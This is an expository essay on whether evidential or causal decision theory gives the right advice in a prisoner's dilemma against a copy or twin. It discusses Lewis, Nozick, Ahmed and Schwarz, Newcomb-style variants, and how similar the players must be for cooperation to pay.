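# Evidential decision theory's case for cooperating with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma

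## The game against a copy, and why the two theories disagree

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players must each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) follows the usual account in crediting the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells who can each confess or stay silent.

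In a single round, a player cannot reward or punish the other's earlier choices as she could in repeated play. If the two players are also apart and unable to communicate, the case for defecting seems conclusive. Some philosophers think it fails when the other player reasons just as she does. Her choice is then strong evidence that the other is making the same choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats this as a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theory (CDT) does not, because her choice does not influence the other's.

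Robert Nozick had already discussed a dilemma between twins in his 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". A twin, or copy, is a player whom one believes to decide in the same way as oneself. A perfect twin is certain to make the same choice, while an imperfect twin is only more likely to. Experimenters have found that real siblings cooperate more often than strangers do, but no one suggests that they do so because of the evidential argument.

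David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, replaced the prison sentences with money. Each of two separated players sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take it or leave it. Each also receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves her thousand. Taking the thousand is defecting (Lewis calls it "ratting") and leaving it is cooperating. The following table shows one player's winnings, and her twin faces the same table.

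| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two expected values

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cr(S) is her credence in S, and Cr(S | A) is her credence in S supposing A is true. Under both theories, she should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by likelihood, but the theories differ in how they set those weights.

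On EDT, she weights each outcome by her credence in it given that she does the act. If S₁ to Sₙ are the possible states of the world, and u(A, S) is the value to her of doing A in state S, the evidential expected value of A is

V(A) = Cr(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ | A) × u(A, Sₙ).

On CDT, she should choose the act that she expects to bring about the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. So she describes the states in such a way that her act has no effect on which of them obtains, and weights them by her plain credences:

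U(A) = Cr(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ).

In Lewis's game the states are the twin's two possible moves. Let *a* be the player's credence that the twin cooperates given that she herself cooperates, and *b* her credence that the twin cooperates given that she defects. If value is proportional to money, EDT compares

V(cooperate) = 1,000,000*a* with V(defect) = 1,001,000*b* + 1,000(1 − *b*).

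With a perfect twin, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so she should cooperate.

The only credence that matters in CDT is the player's overall credence *p* that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p*, and defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The player's certainty that the two moves will match fixes *a* and *b*, but it does not constrain *p* or change the $1,000 difference.

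### The causal case for defecting

The calculation with *p* is hardly needed, since defecting is better in each column of the table. This argument relies on the principle of dominance, which is that a player should choose one act over another if it is better in every possible state of the world. To apply the principle here, she must know her own payoffs, but she doesn't need to know her twin's, believe that her twin is rational, or have any opinion about what her twin will do.

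Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are, and however sure they are of deciding alike. He argued that a player who defects is better off than he would have been otherwise, "since he would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted." Cooperating costs the player $1,000 whether or not the million is coming to him. A good decision, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "aims for the good and not just signs of the good." The causal theorist objects that a player who cooperates gives up $1,000 for good news about his twin, whose choice would have been the same anyway.

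Wolfgang Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, add an argument from a well-informed friend, which carries over easily to the twin. Suppose a friend who wishes the player well has seen what the twin did and can signal whether to take the thousand. If the twin defected, the friend will signal "take it", so that the player gets $1,000 instead of nothing. If the twin cooperated, the friend will also signal "take it", so that the player gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The player can work this out in advance, so she can follow the advice without seeing the signal, or even without having such a friend.

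The friend's advice does more than repeat the dominance argument. People use expected values because they do not know all the facts, and so cannot simply choose the act that is best given those facts. Here the player does know which act is best given all the facts, although she does not know the facts themselves, and under EDT she should choose the other one. Still, the friend takes the twin's move as given and asks what the player should add to it. Causal theorists think one should deliberate in exactly this way, so an opponent who rejects the method will not feel bound by the advice. Arif Ahmed, whose *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a book-length defence of EDT, rejects this use of dominance.

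### When dominance applies

Nobody accepts dominance reasoning without restriction. Schwarz gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws up a table with two states, "I will pass" and "I will not pass". In either state she has more fun if she doesn't study, so not studying dominates. This reasoning is plainly bad, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. If she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, then with the values Schwarz gives the four outcomes, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

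So the states must be independent of the acts, but the two theories disagree about which kind of independence is required. For an evidential theorist, the student's mistake was to use states that are evidentially dependent on her act, because her credence in passing is higher given that she studies. For a causal theorist, her mistake was to use states that her act influences. The exam can't settle which diagnosis is right, because its states depend on her act in both ways. In the game against a twin, the player has no influence on the twin's move, so by the causal standard dominance applies and she should defect. But the twin's move is evidentially dependent on hers, as strongly as it could be if the twin is perfect, so by the evidential standard dominance reasoning fails here as it did for the student.

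An evidential theorist can draw up a different table, with the states "my twin matches me" and "my twin does not match me". Cooperating now yields $1,000,000 in the first state and nothing in the second, while defecting yields $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second, so neither act dominates. With a perfect twin, the player is certain of a match whatever she does, so her choice is no evidence about which state holds, and only the payoffs in the first state matter. The causal theorist will object that this table repeats the student's error, because the player's choice determines whether the moves match but has no effect on the twin's move. Each side therefore has a principled reason to reject the other's table.

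Nozick tried to break the tie with a parallel case. In 1974, as a guest in Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he described a man who knows that either S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards the scholarly life. T had neither the disease nor the inclination. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to playing professional baseball, whether or not he has the gene. But he reasons that choosing scholarship would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The father's identity was settled long ago, and the son's choice of career changes only his estimate of it. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning still applies when an act is evidence about the state but does not influence it.

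Most people will share Nozick's verdict on the ballplayer, but that doesn't commit them to defecting against a twin. Nozick himself warned that one can't settle a hard case merely by producing a similar easy one, since whatever makes one easy and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. A defender of cooperation can therefore agree about the ballplayer and look for a relevant difference between the two cases.

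### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Gardner's readers had been writing in about Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Nozick's 1969 paper introduced to philosophers. A person may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If she is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever choice she makes, EDT values taking one box at $950,000 and taking both at $51,000. CDT favours taking both, because the contents are already settled. Of the first 148 readers to write to Gardner's magazine with a solution, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both; most of the others thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent.

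Schwarz sets his students a variant of Newcomb's problem that makes EDT look odd. Before the choice, the predictor threatens to show the person what is in the opaque box unless she pays 100,000. EDT recommends paying. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever she finds, and a predictor who foresees this will have left the opaque box empty. If she pays, she stays ignorant and can take one box, with an expected payoff of 850,000. To a causal theorist, she is paying 100,000 to avoid free and useful information.

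Lewis claimed that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. He reduced each problem to three conditions and showed that the first two are the same. In both problems, I am offered a thousand, which I can take or leave. I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it. The third condition seems to differ. In the dilemma, I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand, whereas in Newcomb's problem I get it if and only if someone has predicted that I will leave mine.

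Lewis closed this gap by stripping the predictor down:

1. The prediction need not come before the choice. It could come at the same moment or even afterwards, provided that the choice has no effect on it.
2. Nobody need actually predict anything. It is enough that some process goes on whose result could support a prediction, and that the million depends on the result.
3. The best process of this kind is simulation: make a replica of me, put it in a replica of my predicament, and see whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or it might be a pattern of beads on an abacus.
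4. The most readily available replica of me is another person in the same predicament, namely you, my fellow player.

If you leave your thousand, that could support a prediction that I leave mine, so the third condition is the same in the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem. You may be a poor replica of me, but Lewis calculated that with these payoffs the two theories disagree even when the replica does barely better than chance.

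If this is right, nobody can consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem on evidential grounds and then defect against a sufficiently similar twin, or do the reverse. Some philosophers had declined to trust their intuitions about Newcomb's problem because it is so fanciful. The argument also removes that excuse, since, as Lewis replied, prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life."

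### Objections to the identity

Howard Sobel replied in 1985 that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems, because a player can be nearly certain that the two choices will match even when hers is no evidence about the other's. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will defect and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that the other player will. She is then about 98% sure that they will do the same thing. But if she supposes that she cooperates, she still expects the other to defect. *a* and *b* are both 0.01, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should defect. Sobel did count psychological twins as a genuine Newcomb case, because their choices match as a result of their similar thinking. He later argued in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that not every version of Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

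Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, accepts Sobel's example but denies that it undermines Lewis's position. He argues that a replica is someone who reasons in a similar way to the player, and that a player can expect the other to make the same decision without expecting her to reason similarly. This reply seems correct. Lewis rated a replica by averaging the player's credence in a match given each of the player's two possible acts. For the player just described, that average is exactly one half, which is no better than chance.

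José Luis Bermúdez made a more radical objection in 2013, arguing that a game cannot be both a genuine prisoner's dilemma and a Newcomb problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, he held, the player must be able to take all four outcomes seriously. In a Newcomb problem, she must also be highly confident that she and the other player are replicas. But then she regards the two outcomes in which their moves differ as practically impossible, so she can no longer believe she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, answered that this argument is unsound and that Lewis was right. Badici rejects the demand for high confidence. Lewis required only some process whose result could support a prediction, however shaky, and another person in the same position provides one. The players can therefore doubt that their moves will match and take all four outcomes seriously.

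Bermúdez also argued that the dilemma is a strategic problem, in which two agents each respond to what the other may do, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no stake in the outcome and so is not really a player. Badici replies that a predictor can be said to prefer true predictions to false ones. This reply is a little strained, and Lewis may not need it. He compared the decisions that the two choosers face. If the choosers have the same payoffs, credences and lack of influence, they face the same decision, whether or not the other party cares about the outcome.

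Badici's answer about the four outcomes does not settle the case of the perfect twin. He says that one might question whether near-certainty of a match rules out a prisoner's dilemma, but he does not pursue the matter. The definition of the game depends on how the four payoffs rank, not on how likely each one is, so by that definition the game against a perfect twin is still a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez, however, points out a difficulty for the causal argument, which compares each outcome that the player thinks possible with one that she is certain will not occur. Lewis accepted that comparison because he was asking what would happen if she chose otherwise. Someone who finds it empty can suppose that the twin is slightly unreliable. All four outcomes are then possible, and with a million at stake against a thousand, EDT and CDT still disagree about what to do.

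## Ahmed's defence of the evidential answer, and the causal replies

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) assumes that some things cause others, but argues that this belief has no special use in making decisions. In his view, a player needs to know what her acts indicate about the outcomes she cares about, whether the acts cause those outcomes or are only symptoms of them. He describes his argument as consisting largely of "schemes for extracting money" from people who disagree.

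Ahmed's defence starts from the claim that EDT is simpler than CDT because it doesn't rely on information about causal relations, as Weirich (2015) reports in his review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. If EDT's advice is never worse, a decision-maker can do without that information. So a defender of CDT has to produce a case in which considering causes leads to a better decision.

Wolfgang Schwarz, who worked through the book in a series of blog posts, agrees in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality* that EDT is conceptually simpler and counts that in its favour. Ahmed also complains that CDT is harder to apply, because the player must evaluate extremely detailed hypotheses about how likely each outcome would be given each act. Schwarz replies that this only reflects Ahmed's starting point, a ranking of propositions by how welcome the news of them would be. If the starting point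 is instead a ranking by how good it would be if they were true, EDT is the theory that needs the detailed hypotheses. He calls this part of the contest "a tie". Simplicity is therefore a modest advantage, and a single case in which EDT clearly recommends the wrong act would outweigh it.

### The one realistic test

In chapter 4 of the book, Ahmed examines medical, economic and psychological cases that other writers had offered as real-life Newcomb problems. In the best known, a woman believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't smoke, and almost everyone thinks this conclusion is wrong. Ahmed replies with the tickle defence, which is that because she already knows her own desires, smoking gives her no further evidence about her genes. EDT and CDT then both imply that she should smoke, so the case doesn't distinguish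 between them.

Schwarz writes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* that Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. Two players may reason alike as well as have similar desires, so a player who knows her own desires may still learn something about the other player from her own choice. Ahmed thinks ordinary people could reasonably believe this of each other. With Lewis's payoffs, even a slight correlation between their choices is enough for EDT to recommend cooperating.

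Because Ahmed accepts that the case could really arise, he can no longer rely on evidential and causal decision theory giving the same advice, and he has to defend cooperation itself. It helps him that neither answer is obviously wrong, as Schwarz agrees.

Schwarz thinks Ahmed is too strict about what counts as realistic. Suppose you have just taken a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows you a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box containing $1,000 or nothing. Any winnings go to your favourite charity. He explains that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he put money in the opaque box today only if you took that box alone yesterday. You have watched him do this successfully with other people. Schwarz expects many people in this position to be more than 80% confident that the experimenter is telling the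 truth. They would in effect be playing against a copy of themselves from the day before.

He also doubts that it matters much whether a case is realistic. If one can coherently imagine a case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice, that is a problem for EDT, and Ahmed can't answer it just by showing that the case is far-fetched.

### An abrupt change of advice

In section 4.6, Ahmed defends cooperation by arguing that CDT's recommendations change abruptly between cases that hardly differ. CDT is open to this charge because it evaluates an act only by what the act influences, so it can recommend opposite acts in two situations that give a player the same reasons to expect a match.

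Two cases in John Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991) illustrate the complaint. In the first, a prisoner sits opposite a computer that replicates him and his surroundings. The payoffs are the same as in Lewis's game, but in minutes of freedom instead of dollars, and confessing counts as defecting. The replica matches the prisoner 92% of the time, though he doesn't influence it. In the second case, an actor replaces the computer. He watches the prisoner and tries to imitate him, and also succeeds 92% of the time.

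With the actor, CDT recommends staying silent, which yields an average of 920,000 minutes, compared with 81,000 for confessing. With the computer, it recommends confessing, which gains 1,000 minutes whatever the replica does. In both cases, the prisoner is 92% confident of a match whichever button he presses. An evidential theorist will ask why a causal connection should reverse the decision if it doesn't change those odds.

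A causal theorist will answer that the prisoner can bring about the actor's move but not the computer's, and that this is the one difference that matters. The change is also less abrupt than it looks. Suppose the prisoner isn't sure which opponent he faces, and let *w* be his credence that it is the actor. On CDT, staying silent is then worth 840,000*w* − 1,000 minutes more than confessing. This advantage grows steadily with *w*, and CDT recommends silence once *w* exceeds about 0.12%. EDT has thresholds too, so having one doesn't count against CDT in particular. The complaint will persuade someone who already doubts that influence matters, but it gives a convinced causalist little reason to change his mind.

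### Why cooperators end up richer

Ahmed has a more direct argument in chapter 7, where he discusses Newcomb's problem. People who take one box foreseeably end up with more money than people who take two, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. This argument is traditionally put as the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" It also applies to twins, because if a thousand pairs of near-perfect twins play Lewis's game, almost all the cooperators will leave with $1,000,000 and almost all the defectors with $1,000.

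Causalists answer that the cooperators had better opportunities. A cooperator who receives the million has a twin who also cooperated, so she was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum. A defector who leaves with $1,000 was choosing between that and nothing. This reply works even if nobody set out to reward cooperators. Causalists concede, as Weirich notes, that someone who foresees Newcomb's problem may rationally make himself a one-boxer before the prediction, if he can. They still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

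Ahmed, quoted in Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, agrees that taking both boxes is best given the chooser's situation, but says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists simply have an intuition that it matters how things would be if one acted otherwise, and keep to it even though people who ignore such considerations consistently do better. Schwarz replies that evidentialists simply have the opposite intuition, and give up a guaranteed $1,000 for it.

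He adds that comparing winnings is often a bad way to judge decisions. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but that is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. He also uses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which followers of EDT end up poorer. In this case, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

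EDT favours the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. CDT recommends the Yankees. Over many games, on average, the CDT bettor gains 70 cents a game and the EDT bettor loses 70 cents.

Ahmed replies that "foreseeably" should mean foreseeable on the information the bettor has when she chooses. Once she knows that she will win, the Red Sox bet has the higher expected return, and her long-run record no longer matters. Schwarz accepts that EDT does not do foreseeably worse in this sense, but objects that judging a rule by its expected payoff conditional on the chosen act, given the agent's evidence, is just judging it by EDT. A causalist who compares only players facing the same box contents, or the same move by the twin, likewise presupposes CDT. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral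 justification for his own method either, and concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question. Brian Weatherson goes further, arguing that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument, since EDT foreseeably does worse than some prominent versions of CDT in other cases.

Schwarz's diagnosis seems right. Both sides agree on how much money each group makes, but they disagree about which players it is fair to compare. This disagreement matters more for Ahmed than for his opponents, because the argument from the groups' winnings is the only argument for taking one box that he discusses at any length.

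### Betting on the Past

Ahmed's next case replaces the predictor with the past. Alice is confident that her choice is both free and determined by earlier events. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

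Bet 1 leaves Alice $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, and she can't affect the past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, then the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2. Ahmed thinks this is plainly right, and that Alice is sure to lose if she takes the causally dominant bet. The truth of P always matches Alice's bet, just as a perfect twin's move always matches the player's own.

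Weirich answers that the sure loss doesn't show that Bet 1 is a mistake. If Alice takes Bet 1, she learns that P is false, and given that P is false, she would have lost $10 on the other bet. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where causalists still think it irrational to leave the $1,000 behind. The reply is consistent, but a reader who thinks it absurd to defect against a perfect twin will find taking Bet 1 equally absurd.

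Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, suspects that the case is appealing partly because of how Ahmed describes it. If P means only that Alice will take Bet 2 and that this won't happen by chance, she can make P false by taking Bet 1, so CDT also recommends Bet 2. CDT gives the same answer if the bookmaker decides who has won by watching what she does, because the payoff then depends on her act. The case tests CDT only if P is solely about the state of the world in the distant past and the payoff depends directly on that state. It then looks to Schwarz like an ordinary Newcomb problem, and so far as he has any intuition about it, he favours the causal answer.

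He finds Ahmed's companion case, Betting on the Laws, much harder for CDT. A person has strong evidence for a deterministic system of laws, and must affirm it by raising her hand or deny it by lowering her hand. She wants to speak truly, so surely she should affirm it. But suppose she holds the distant past fixed, as a causalist would:

- If the past and the laws together entail that she lowers her hand, then raising it would mean affirming laws that are false, while lowering it leaves some small chance that her denial is true.
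- If they do not entail this, then the laws would have to be false if she lowered her hand, so her denial would certainly be true.

Denying the laws seems better either way.

Cian Dorr proposes that if the agent acted differently, the distant past would have been different too, although she would not have caused the difference. When CDT is stated in terms of what would happen if she acted, it then gives Ahmed's preferred answer in both cases. Schwarz objects that nothing good would happen as a result of her act, so it is unclear why the act should get any credit. He is tempted to say that there is no fact about what one should do in either case.

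Melissa Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against a related puzzle that Adam Elga developed from Ahmed's cases. Elga proved that no single set of credences allows CDT to recommend both betting on the deterministic laws one believes in and taking the extra prize in a Newcomb problem based on those laws. Fusco accepts the proof but points out that credences can change during deliberation. As a person considers the prizes, she may become more confident that she will choose one act, and so more confident that the laws predicted it. She can therefore start both problems with the same credences and finish them with different ones. If she faces both problems at once, the prizes add together, and the combined problem need not be a Newcomb problem. This answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't make it easier to accept Bet 1.

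### Newcomb-Insurance

The causal case against cooperating relies on the claim that the player knows she would have done better by defecting. Ahmed's version of the underlying principle is roughly that an option is irrational if you know that some identifiable alternative would have left you better off, given your situation. He argues that causalists can't consistently hold this principle, because CDT can lead a person to make a sequence of choices that violates it.

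In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if the predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone. After she has chosen, but before she opens the box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. There are four possible sequences, with these total winnings:

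| Sequence | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is more than 75% reliable, CDT and EDT both recommend betting that he is right. A causalist who foresees making that bet compares only the first and third rows. If she thinks the predictor more likely than not foresaw two boxes, CDT tells her to take both. She ends up with $25, although taking one box and betting "wrong" would have given her $75 whatever the prediction was. If the predictor is 90% reliable, EDT recommends the first row, which is worth $105 on average. The fourth row pays $50 more than the first in both columns, so a follower of EDT also makes a sequence of choices that breaks the principle. This is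 not an objection to Ahmed, because he already rejects the principle for single choices when he defends cooperating with a twin.

Weirich answers that the principle can hold for single choices without holding for sequences. A person has direct control over a single option, but only indirect control over a sequence, which she carries out one choice at a time. On his view, we judge an option by comparing it with its alternatives, and a sequence by checking whether each choice in it was rational. Ahmed doubts that causalists have any independent motive for this distinction, though Weirich had defended it in a 2010 book on collective rationality.

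The distinction is plausible, since the player can't decide at the first stage how she will bet at the second. It also leaves the causal argument about twins intact, because Lewis's game involves only one choice. But a causalist who accepts it can no longer treat every known, avoidable loss as a sign of irrationality, and must explain why it is a mistake to lose $1,000 in one step but not to lose $50 in two.

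### Doubles that do whatever one does

Some defenders of cooperation think a player facing a perfect copy has more than evidence about the other's move. Leslie imagines coming to what looks like a huge mirror, but when he puts out his hand, he touches flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the person facing him is his double. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He doesn't cause his double's throw, but he can make certain it happens by throwing a stone himself, which Leslie calls "quasi-causing" it.

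He insists this is more than giving himself evidence. In such a universe, if he threw a stone, his double would throw one too. He thinks dominance reasoning fails both against a replica and against someone whose moves the player really does control, because it treats the two choices as if they were disconnected.

Leslie restricts quasi-causation to behaviour that comes from similar natures. A person who smokes does not quasi-cause his identical twin to have a gene for a terrible disease, even if the gene inclines people to smoke, because the gene is part of what makes the twins alike and not something they do. The restriction also offers a way to distinguish a player with a double from Nozick's ballplayer, who tried to avoid a fatal gene by his choice of career. The player's choice would ensure what her double chooses, but the ballplayer's would not ensure anything about his genes.

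A double can exist without a symmetrical universe. Suppose someone copies a deterministic computer program, separates the two copies and gives them identical inputs. If they play the dilemma against each other, they must make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect. Some people describe each copy as controlling the other's move without causing it.

A causalist can reply that "control" is the wrong word, because each copy's move comes from its own program and inputs, and neither copy contributes to the other's move. Schwarz's objection to Dorr also applies here: even if the double would have acted differently, nothing good happens to the player as a result of what she does. Leslie answers that quasi-causation guarantees an outcome just as well as causation does, and that a guarantee is what a player wants.

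Leslie says that his double would act differently if he did, which Lewis denied. Ahmed's argument doesn't depend on who is right. He concedes that taking both boxes is best given the situation one is in, but denies that this settles what is rational. For him, it is enough that the player's credence in her twin's cooperation is higher given that she cooperates than given that she defects. His argument needs no new kind of control, but he has to persuade people to ignore a comparison that most of them find natural, between what would happen if they cooperated and what would happen if they defected. Leslie accepts the comparison but disputes its result, so his argument could appeal to someone who believes that rational choice depends on it.

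In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) recommends options that are evidence of good outcomes, even if they do nothing to cause them. He argues briefly for this, but mainly aims to make vivid what EDT means. He rejects the idea that choices come from some part of a person that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. He thinks that decision-making is as open to outside influence as digestion, and that only EDT fully accommodates this.

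## How alike the two players must be

If Ahmed is right, a player should cooperate with a perfect twin. But few people will ever play against one, so the evidential case matters in practice only if it extends to imperfect twins. How similar the twin has to be depends partly on the payoffs.

### What the payoffs require

Let R be a player's payoff if both cooperate and P her payoff if both defect. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone and S the payoff for cooperating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, R is greater than P, and P is greater than S. As before, *a* and *b* are her credences that the twin cooperates, given that she herself cooperates or defects. EDT recommends cooperating when

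*a*R + (1 − *a*)S > *b*T + (1 − *b*)P.

With Lewis's payoffs, this becomes 1,000,000*a* > 1,000,000*b* + 1,000, or *a* − *b* > 0.001. So a player should leave the thousand if she thinks her twin is 50.2% likely to cooperate given that she cooperates, and 50% likely given that she defects.

Lewis put the same condition in terms of reliability. The player's credence in a match is *a* given that she cooperates and 1 − *b* given that she defects. The average of these two credences must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, this threshold is 0.5005. Lewis allowed that *r* might be somewhat higher, because extra money usually matters less to people who already have a lot. But even if the thousand were worth a hundredth as much as the million, the average would only have to exceed 0.505.

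Lewis wrote in a footnote that below this threshold both theories recommend defecting, and "on any conception, it is rational to rat." This can happen because the players are too different, because they both tend to choose at random, or because the thousand is worth too much compared with the million.

Lewis's payoffs make the threshold unusually low. Suppose the player thinks the chance of a match is the same whichever way she chooses, and call it *c*. Then *a* = *c* and *b* = 1 − *c*, and she should cooperate when

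*c* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

R − P is how much more a player gets when both cooperate than when both defect. T − S is how much more a lone defector gets than a lone cooperator. Since T − S is always larger, *c* must be above one half. A perfect twin always meets the condition, because R is greater than P.

Schwarz gives a more conventional example in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his lecture notes. If both prisoners confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets eight years. Schwarz supposes that a prisoner is 80% confident that his partner will choose as he does. Counting each year as −1, silence is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, and confessing is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4. EDT therefore recommends silence, as it would for any chance of a match above 2/3.

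The threshold is 10/14, or about 0.71, in a game that pays $10 to a lone defector, $5 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection and nothing to a lone cooperator. A player who is 60% confident of a match should therefore cooperate in Lewis's game and defect in the other two, even against the same person.

### A twin who is only partly similar

It is hard to judge directly whether the chance of a match is 0.6 or 0.7. A simple model of where the correlation comes from can help. Suppose the player has credence *s* that the other player shares her decision procedure and so will choose as she does. If the other player doesn't share it, she cooperates with a fixed probability *k*. Suppose also that the player's own choice tells her nothing about whether they share a procedure. Then

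*a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*k* and *b* = (1 − *s*)*k*,

so *a* − *b* = *s*. In Lewis's game, she should cooperate if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that the other player shares her procedure. In the $10 game, the condition is *s* > (1 + 4*k*)/(5 + 4*k*), which also depends on how cooperative the other player would otherwise be. The table shows how large *s* must be in each game.

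| Game | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's game | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Schwarz's prison terms | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| $10 game | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

In the $10 game, the case for cooperating gets weaker as other people become more cooperative. The other player's cooperation is worth $9 to a defector but only $5 to a cooperator, so a player who expects strangers to cooperate gains more by defecting. In the prison game, the case gets stronger as others become more cooperative, because a partner's silence saves a silent prisoner seven years and a confessing one only five.

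A critic may object that nobody knows how to set these numbers. For a perfect twin, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 by definition, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a sibling or a colleague shares one's decision procedure. CDT recommends defecting whatever the numbers are. The objection is weak in Lewis's game, where almost any estimate of similarity is high enough. It is much stronger in the $10 game. If *k* is 0.5 and the player can say only that *s* is between 0.2 and 0.6, EDT gives her no clear advice. Its defenders can fairly reply that people often have to act on rough credences, for example when they buy insurance. But with ordinary payoffs, the strength of the case for cooperating still depends on how good the estimate is.

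Records of past games might help, and the useful comparison is between how often cooperators meet cooperators and how often defectors meet cooperators. The overall rate of matching is the wrong measure because two players' moves can match often even though neither move is evidence about the other, as in Sobel's example.

### Whether one's own choice predicts other people's

Psychologists have for decades studied a related phenomenon called the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, describes the original 1977 experiment, in which Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!" Those who agreed estimated on average that about 62% of students would do it, while those who refused estimated 29%.

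*False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies in 1985 and found a highly significant false consensus effect of moderate size. Ahmed cites the effect as a reason to think that people commonly treat their own choices as evidence about other people's. He argues that this need not be irrational, even though the effect is called "false".

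Dawes had argued in 1989 that the usual test for the effect doesn't show a mistake. Suppose two people each draw one chip from a bag containing an unknown mixture of red and blue. The person who draws blue should estimate a higher proportion of blue chips than the person who draws red. A person's own response is likewise a sample of one. If a single response could never change an estimate, a hundred thousand responses couldn't either, because they are single responses added one at a time.

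One of his examples shows how much a single response can reveal. One third of people agree with one statement, and two thirds agree with another. A person responds to one of the two, chosen at random, without knowing whether it is the more popular one. If she agrees, the chance that it is the more popular statement rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so she should expect 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of people to agree. If she disagrees, she should expect 4/9 of people to agree.

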